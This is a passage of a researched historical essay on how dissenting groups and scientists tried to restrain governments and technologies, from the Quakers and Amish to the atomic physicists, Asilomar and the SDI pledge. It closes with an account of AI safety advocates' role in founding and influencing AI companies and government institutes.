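The Amish have not tried to make their neighbours give up cars, and very few have. They have sometimes changed the law, but mainly to protect their own way of life. In the early 1960s tax officials seized and sold three horses from an Amish farmer who would not pay into Social Security, the government pension scheme. Amish leaders took their case to Washington, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of groups like theirs from the scheme. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.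 The Amish generally avoid lawsuits, and a committee of outsiders led by a Lutheran pastor organised the defence. A group that only wants the government to leave it alone may still need friends who are willing to deal with the government.

The school case also raised the question of who loses opportunities when a group keeps apart. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but not those of all the children, who might have wanted to become pianists or astronauts.

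### Did American fundamentalists withdraw?

American fundamentalists seem at first to have done what Albert Jay Nock recommended, preserving their beliefs among a faithful few until the time was right. They were Protestants who defended the literal truth of the Bible against liberal theology and the theory of evolution. In the traditional story, reporters humiliated them at the 1925 trial of John Scopes, a Tennessee teacher accused of teaching evolution. The fundamentalists then, the story goes, retreated into their own churches and schools and stayed out of politics until 1979, when the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell helped found the Moral Majority, a conservative campaign group.

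After American fundamentalists failed to win control of the big northern churches in the 1920s, many put their effort into Bible colleges, missions, publishers and radio programmes. The historian Joel Carpenter showed in *Revive Us Again* (1997) that the movement grew while outsiders thought it was dying.

But recent historians argue that fundamentalists stayed in politics. Mississippi and Arkansas banned the teaching of evolution after the Scopes trial, and in 1928 many fundamentalist preachers campaigned against Al Smith, the Catholic presidential candidate. Matthew Avery Sutton's *American Apocalypse* (2014) describes fundamentalists' attacks on Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. Daniel K. Williams's *God's Own Party* (2010) traces their alliance with the Republican Party to the decades before Falwell's campaign.

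Falwell himself preached withdrawal in 1965, when he told his congregation that ministers should win souls and not join marches. He was criticising clergy who supported the civil rights movement, and he had earlier defended racial segregation in a sermon. For a white southern preacher at that time, staying out of politics meant not challenging segregation.

The effort grew in the 1970s. Fundamentalists already had television programmes, mailing lists and thousands of pastors who could register voters, and conservative organisers in Washington wanted their help. Fundamentalists also needed political power to protect the schools they had built to keep apart from the rest of society. In 1978 tax officials proposed ending tax exemptions for private schools that had grown up as public schools desegregated and still had few Black pupils. The historian Randall Balmer thinks this proposal did more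 than abortion to start the movement, though others give abortion and feminism more weight.

### What withdrawal cost other people

Keeping apart preserved the Amish way of life and helped the Quakers recover a principle that their legislators had been compromising, but other people bore some of the harm. The peace of 1758 did not last, and in December 1763 a group of frontier settlers called the Paxton Boys murdered twenty Conestoga people, whose community had lived peacefully under treaties with Penn's government. They killed six in their village and the other fourteen in a workhouse where officials had put them for safety. Hundreds of armed men then marched towards Philadelphia, where about 140 other Native people had taken refuge. Some young Quakers broke the sect's rules by taking up weapons to defend the refugees. Benjamin Franklin and other leaders persuaded the marchers to turn back,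 but nobody stood trial for the murders.

We can't be sure that more Quakers in the Assembly would have prevented this. Quakers held a majority when Penn's sons defrauded the Delaware people of a large area of land in 1737, and they still held it when the governor declared war and offered the first scalp bounties. But Quakers who had resigned could no longer vote on defence or use the Assembly to press for a prosecution.

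In North Carolina, the Quakers' withdrawal from power harmed people they had freed. A 1777 law allowed officials to seize them and sell them back into slavery, and the Quakers did not have the political power to stop it. Although Quakers expelled slaveholders, from 1808 their North Carolina Yearly Meeting took legal ownership of several hundred enslaved people to protect them and let them live almost as if they were free. It later helped many of them move to places where they could be legally free.

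## What happened when scientists opposed a technology their own field was building?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb tried most of the strategies the Quakers had tried, but over a couple of decades instead of a century. Some persuaded one president to pursue the bomb, then failed to persuade the next to hold it back. One resigned, and others lobbied Congress, sat on government committees or met Soviet colleagues in private. Unlike the Quakers and Fabians, they also had the advantage that very few people could do their work. How much this helped depended on whether the government already doubted the weapon's value, whether it could replace those who refused, and whether the scientists agreed with one another.

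### How Szilard helped to start the bomb project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, writes that Szilard kept the idea secret for six years. After German chemists split uranium, Szilard also asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published evidence that a chain reaction might work. German physicists alerted their government within days. Szilard's attempt failed because it needed every capable laboratory to join.

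He then tried to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning that a new kind of bomb might be possible and asking the government to support research. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. The letter's first result was a committee that provided $6,000, though people often describe the letter as the origin of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

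The British had reached this conclusion without Szilard. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, had begun work in 1939, and two refugees in Birmingham soon did so independently. So the Americans would probably have taken up the idea eventually even if Szilard had stayed silent. But his persuasion suited its audience, because he was offering a government that expected war a weapon that might help win it.

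### Why the scientists could not stop the bombing of Japan

Germany surrendered in May 1945, ending the danger that had motivated Szilard. In June, a seven-member committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a secret report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

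The Franck Report opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not one expected countries to agree to control nuclear weapons. If agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for it, whereas a demonstration might help build that trust. If agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States should keep the weapon hidden and extend its lead. The report expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with considerable help from spies.

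The committee's forecast was better than most, but other scientists gave the government different advice. Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, served on a scientific panel that advised the War Department. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

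In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues then appealed directly to President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says in its introduction to the *Szilard Petition* that neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with its signers' job titles, infers that the lists were for retaliation.

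The Chicago scientists were divided. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes a poll that July in which 150 of them chose among five options.

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 69 |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 39 |
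| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 3 |

Only 19 of the 150 scientists polled ruled out using the bomb against Japan. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a town. An official who wanted to go ahead could read the result as support.

The scientists had also lost most of their bargaining power by then. The first test took place on 16 July, the day before the petition was dated. The army had its bombs and the crews to drop them, so the attack could have gone ahead even if every signer had resigned.

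### The scientist who left Los Alamos

Rotblat had acted earlier. He had joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote forty years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him privately about a coming arms race.

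Joseph Rotblat asked to leave because he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989) that James Chadwick, who led the British team, brought the news in October. The New York Review of Books suggests a slightly later date, because American investigators found their best evidence after reaching Strasbourg in late 1944.

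The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented much of it, and the security chief admitted it was worthless. But he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened him with arrest if he did. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

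In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

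Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which was ready less than seven months later. He was one experimental physicist among thousands of staff, so his case supports refusal even less than the hypothetical laboratory that replaced nine out of ten refusers. Hirschman thought a conspicuous exit could work almost like voice, but security officers prevented Rotblat from explaining his. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving, so his exit lost whatever influence it might have had on them.

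A larger and more open departure might have mattered. In late 1944 the laboratory was still struggling with implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing it with explosives. If the implosion specialists had left together, they might have delayed the plutonium bomb past the end of the war. But there is no sign that many were willing to leave, and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not use implosion.

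### Winning civilian control

After the war the scientists could speak in public, and they were much more successful. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it and went to Washington, where congressmen and journalists wanted somebody to explain the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946, and a commission of five civilians took charge of atomic energy in January 1947.

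The scientists were not united on this either. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi at first endorsed the War Department's bill, partly because they feared that delay would paralyse research. But many younger scientists had seen military secrecy at first hand and strongly opposed the bill. They had allies among Truman's own officials, some of whom disliked the bill because it weakened the president's control over atomic energy. The scientists' lobbying probably decided the outcome in Congress, though they were helping one part of the government to defeat another.

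The new civilian commission's main job was to produce atomic bombs, and the American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950. The scientists had also hoped for international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms.

### Advising against the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 the physicists had a formal role in government. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission on technical matters. After the Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

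Eight of the nine members met at the end of October 1949, and all eight advised against it. Nobody yet had a design that was likely to work, and they thought the existing bombs could deter an attack. They also had moral objections to a weapon with no limit on its destructive power. Six said the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the country first to invite other nations to join in renouncing it.

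Three of the five commissioners also opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. But Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and other physicists were telling officials and senators that the Soviets would build it anyway, and the military wanted it. Truman met his advisers on 31 January 1950. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and it exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT.

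The committee had almost everything that advocates of permeation or elite persuasion would recommend. It had access and prestige, its members were nearly unanimous, and it gave its advice before the government had committed itself. But Truman had no doubt that the weapon was worth having if the Soviets might get it, and he had other eminent physicists to listen to.

Belfield points out that most of the opponents continued to take part after Truman's decision. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, refused at first but joined after the Korean War began. Belfield also reports that Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, believed the only person to leave over the hydrogen bomb was Ellsberg's own father, who designed factories and kept his reason private.

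Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, and in June 1954 it voted four to one not to restore it, the day before his consulting contract expired. The charges mostly concerned his past association with communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Other government advisers could see that they might be punished for dissent even after losing the argument. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

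### What Rotblat achieved through Pugwash

Rotblat returned to Britain and took up medical physics, so that he could decide how people used his research. He helped found an association of atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the uses and dangers of nuclear energy. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had a country house.

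The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private discussions. The conferences had little money. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, relays that the American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year and usually had to manage on about half that. One sponsor, Eaton, was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which exposed the scientists to attack, but when they dropped him they struggled to replace his money.

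People who negotiated the 1963 treaty, which banned all but underground nuclear tests, gave Pugwash some of the credit. But by then the public was also frightened of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, had contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) cites the treaty as one of his examples to argue that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. The treaty reduced fallout, but both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

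Historians can trace Pugwash's influence in more detail in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence systems each, and later to one. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. If one side could stop some missiles, the other would build more. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles the enemy had left.

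*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which relies largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's work, describes how this argument spread to the Soviet Union. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Soviet scientists had access to the country's leaders, who eventually used similar arguments in public and in talks with the Americans.

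Evidence is missing on what the scientists told those leaders and whether it changed their minds. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control agreement for its own sake, and they may have decided that missile defence would never work well. The case study considers two possibilities about equally likely. Either the leaders still had hopes for the technology, in which case the scientists' arguments were probably crucial, or their technical advisers had already given up on it. The case study covers Pugwash because it looked like an unusual success, so it shows what such meetings might achieve at best.

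Karnofsky also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial to his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had reason to be generous to the founder of a peace organisation, but two of his advisers had attended its conferences. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Rotblat's resignation had not delayed the bomb, but it gave him a reputation for acting on his principles, and thirteen years later he was helping to run a channel between the two sides of the Cold War.

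### Ending the American biological weapons programme

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had more success opposing biological weapons. In 1963 he spent a summer at the US government's arms control agency and learned that the army was developing them, partly because they were cheap. He thought their low cost was a reason not to develop them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons.

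In 1967 Meselson and his colleagues delivered a petition to the White House, signed by about 5,000 scientists, asking for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Little happened until Richard Nixon became president and made Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, his national security adviser. Meselson sent Kissinger papers setting out the case. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile.

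Meselson's access and his argument helped, but he was asking the government to give up little. Nixon's defence secretary had himself asked for a review, and many officials thought biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little military use. The army was also under pressure in Congress after thousands of sheep died near one of its nerve gas testing grounds in Utah in 1968. Meselson only had to give a president who already doubted the weapon a good reason to abandon it, and did not need to organise a refusal by the army's microbiologists.

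The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to ban biological weapons in a 1972 treaty. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield attributes this partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans would cheat too, though he adds that powerful Soviet officials had an interest in the programme's growth. Meselson had persuaded the American government, but nobody had comparable access to the Soviet government.

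### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had assessed the risks.

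As far as anyone knows, all the laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk, such as using special laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

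The scientists did not all agree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause without such rules. This case differed from the bomb in several ways. The people asking for the pause included the inventors of the technique, and few laboratories could use it yet. The main sponsor shared their concern and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. There was no enemy and almost no industry, because the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, did not start until 1976.

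The sacrifice was also small. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, and the scientists could expect to resume them afterwards. It shows how a field can adopt a safety convention, but not whether the same people would have given up genetic engineering altogether. Regulators relaxed most of the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened. Critics have complained that the scientists limited the discussion to safety and left out larger questions, such as whether anyone should alter human genes.

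### Refusing money for missile defence

The largest organised refusal by physicists came in the 1980s. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would look for a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative funded research on lasers and other weapons in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

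The signers were much more united than the atomic scientists, but the programme did not need them. Most of its budget went to military contractors and government laboratories, and only a small part went to universities. Its managers said they had more proposals from universities than they could fund. Congress increased spending on the programme from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987.

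The pledge may have had more effect as a public statement of expert opinion than as a boycott. Many members of Congress already doubted that the system would work, and Congress gave Reagan much less money than he asked for. The doubters could cite the signatures, and in 1987 a study by the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether some of the beam weapons were feasible. But Congress also wanted to reduce the budget deficit, and the Soviet threat was fading. The government ended the programme in its original form in 1993, after spending about $30 billion without deploying a shield. We can't tell how much of that would have happened without the pledge.

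### Were the scientists really in a race?

Szilard succeeded in his first act of persuasion but failed in his later attempts to undo its consequences. Haydn Belfield, then a catastrophic risk researcher at Cambridge, uses Szilard and Ellsberg as his two main examples to warn people who might support a rush to build a dangerous technology because they think a rival is ahead.

Belfield argues that there was no race in Szilard's case. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, because its officials thought a bomb would take too long and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious project during the war. He thinks the scientists therefore achieved little except bringing nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have found it easier to agree on controls.

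Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, in the late 1950s. According to secret intelligence, the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked up to seventy hours a week to prevent such an attack, and he did not join the pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of these Soviet missiles at four, while the Americans had about forty.

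From these cases, Belfield concludes that experts should find out whether a rival is really racing before they support a race. He also thinks they should be wary of secrecy, since officials used it to protect the mistaken belief in a missile gap and to keep Rotblat quiet. He wants scientists to remember that governments need their help, and to use the threat of leaving as leverage. He particularly worries that people who fear advanced AI might support a crash programme to build it because they believe China has one. A related charge is that AI safety advocates have already helped start what they feared by encouraging AI companies.

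Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. One was that he was judging with hindsight. Even a modest chance that Hitler would get the bomb first might have justified building it, and Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right at the time. The other was that he had chosen cases that supported his warning. American intelligence also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival, when it expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build their first atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he wanted to show that such mistakes can happen, not that they are typical.

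His estimates of how much the scientists sped things up are also uncertain. The Einstein letter was only one of several causes of the Manhattan Project. The United States had made long-range missiles a top priority by 1955, two years before the missile-gap scare, so the scare probably affected how many missiles the country built more than when it got the first ones.

The history better supports another of his points, that a race is hard to stop once people have invested in it. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and the Kennedy administration went on to deploy about a thousand new missiles after learning that there was no missile gap. Szilard would have needed to check more than once whether he was in a race. In 1939 German physicists were investigating a bomb, so the evidence would have supported going ahead. He would have had to check again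 after 1942, when the answer had changed but the Americans had not yet sent anyone to Europe to find out.

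## What has persuading AI developers and governments achieved?

The AI safety community has persuaded companies to adopt safety policies and governments to set up testing institutes, and in 2026 several chief executives agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Critics say that the community, like Leo Szilard, also helped start what it later tried to restrain. Szilard persuaded a government to begin work on a weapon, and members of the community inspired, funded or founded three of the leading AI companies. It is hard to know how much of this, good or bad, would have happened without the advocates.

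### How the community helped to start the companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried about it long before most others in his field. The first investor, according to Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), was Peter Thiel, who gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, was also a major donor to AI safety. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, so that nobody would need to race. Google bought the company in 2014.

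Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google alone to control AI. Musk and Sutskever had signed an open letter on AI safety earlier that year, at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Alexander is sympathetic to the safety community, but he thinks OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind.

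In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The money bought influence as well as research, and it also went to friends of Karnofsky. Landau-Taylor points out that his roommate, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, as did Amodei's sister Daniela, who later married Karnofsky.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to be more careful. Tallinn led its first funding round. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large donor to effective altruism, later invested $500 million. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him, replaced him.

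### Should the community have opposed the companies?

In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Alexander argued for allying with AI companies. Readers kept asking him why people who feared AI were so friendly with those who built it. He compared this to Exxon and Greenpeace belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties.

He still defended the friendship. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those most responsive to shaming, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff quit, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, and admitted that he had made up the dates. Regulation might slow every American company at once, but not China. Open hostility would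 also put existing support at risk, since the companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety.

The argument depends on careful companies staying careful once they are ahead. Alexander was not confident that they would, and thought Anthropic would probably become like the others eventually.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* offered another explanation for the friendship. Safety researchers and company researchers both tend to want a technological utopia and to think advanced AI is the best way to get it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AI safe. On this account, safety researchers resemble environmentalists who want cleaner oil pipelines, some of whom unsurprisingly go on to work for the oil company.

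Katja Grace replied to Alexander that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought the community had dismissed slowing AI with little consideration, although it happily took on technical problems that might be just as hard. She wrote that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, and her examples included human cloning, nuclear energy and vaccine trials. She also rejected the idea that asking for caution would betray friends at the companies, since many of those friends also thought AI might kill everyone and none of them had a right to endanger the world. If the companies might retaliate, she argued, people should say so rather than call their own silence cooperation.

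Grace's most useful argument was about races. In an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then changed the game so that if either player builds, both are destroyed and lose ten units each. In a third version, this happens half the time.

| Outcome | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys both | Building destroys both half the time |
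|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | builder +9, other −10 | builder −11, other −10 | builder −1, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

Building is always the better choice in the first game and never in the second. In the third, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both choose not to build.

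The better choice also depends heavily on the chance of destruction, *p*. A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. Against an opponent who builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. With these numbers, someone who puts the danger at 10% should therefore race. But Grace invented the numbers, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If destruction meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%.

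This gives persuasion a role it lacked in the earlier example of four companies about to release a model. Those companies lost money by waiting, whatever they believed. If the product might kill its makers, convincing them of the danger changes what is in their interest. But each player must also believe that the other is convinced. A company that puts the risk at 50% should still build if it expects a rival that puts it at 5% to go ahead.

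Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have since built a richer model, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but restricting its supply of chips does not stop it.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

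On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four included Toner, who held the community's board seat, and Sutskever. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to do so. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

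Landau-Taylor goes beyond the evidence in presenting this as an attempt by "AI Doomers" to eject Altman. The directors cited doubts about his honesty, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. But two of the four directors had links to effective altruism, and fear of what OpenAI was building may have made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they distrusted.

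OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little other influence. They had no independent support, unlike the colleges that changed the Tennessee Valley Authority, and they would not explain the dismissal in detail to the employees. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success. The staff and Microsoft controlled the labour and computing power that OpenAI needed, so they decided who ran it.

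### Safety policies and government institutes

Persuasion had more visible success with written policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached given levels of danger and said it would pause if those safeguards were not ready. The group that became METR had helped develop the idea. OpenAI published its own version that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies meeting in Seoul promised to write similar policies.

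The policies spread the way names spread through the groups in Centola's experiment. A company without one began to look careless, and writing one took little effort. Promises that required more resources didn't last as well. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, after the team's leaders left.

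Governments also began to listen in 2023. That November, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety and launched an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and the United States announced its own institute. People from the safety community helped to staff both, and the institutes gave governments technical knowledge they had lacked. But ministers took up the subject only after ChatGPT had made AI famous, so advocacy was not the only cause. The institutes also test models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

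### Did the advocates speed up what they feared?

Landau-Taylor thinks two decades of advocacy have brought about what the advocates wanted to prevent. In his account, they inspired entrepreneurs to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would be immensely powerful. The advocates then supplied early money and, through effective altruist conferences, a steady stream of recruits. He says that in 2013 he raised this danger with two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI. Both agreed that an awareness campaign might well make things worse, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

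The charge depends on how AI would have developed without the advocates, and much of its history would have been the same. Google started a deep learning group in 2011. Researchers in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, using chips that Nvidia sold to video game players. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of this depended on people who feared superintelligence, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had ample commercial reasons to continue.

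Without OpenAI, the public race would probably have started at least a year later, and perhaps several, though nobody can check this. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on making language models larger, and Dario Amodei led much of that work. Google had a capable chatbot of its own by 2021 but did not offer it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google brought out a competitor within four months.

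The advocates' ideas clearly influenced some of OpenAI's founders, though Musk also had a rivalry with Google. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant came more than a year after OpenAI was founded, so it cannot have caused the founding. That sum was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The grant probably did more for OpenAI's reputation among people worried about safety than for its finances.

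Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere. Tallinn has argued that its founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, although he concedes that investors known for caring about safety may have helped it recruit at first. He is defending his own investment, but several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did raise large sums from venture capitalists. Landau-Taylor's accusation is more convincing about recruits, who are harder to replace than money. For years the movement told talented young people that AI was the most important subject in the world and introduced them to the companies working on it.

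Even if the advocates did speed AI up, the result may not have been worse. If language models had arrived five years later, companies would have had cheaper and faster chips and could have moved through the dangerous stages more quickly. The leading developers might also have had no interest in safety. The boom itself drew enormous investment into chips, though, and an earlier start left less time for safety research and legislation. Landau-Taylor does not think delay would help, because he expects American institutions to get worse. But he accuses the movement of failing by its own standards, and most of its members want more time, so the years it may have lost them count against it.

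He also predicted that if advocates convinced the US government that AI would decide humanity's future, the government would develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. So far the government has done neither. President Trump has left development to private companies and, in late September 2026, asked them to sign a voluntary accord. But The New Indian Express quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes this, he has accepted the half of the advocates' message that encourages a race.

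### The broken pledge and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the most safety-minded developer, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic was releasing itself from a commitment with the same argument Alexander had made about Facebook. The promise was the most demanding Anthropic had made, and it lasted about two and a half years without the company ever having to act on it.

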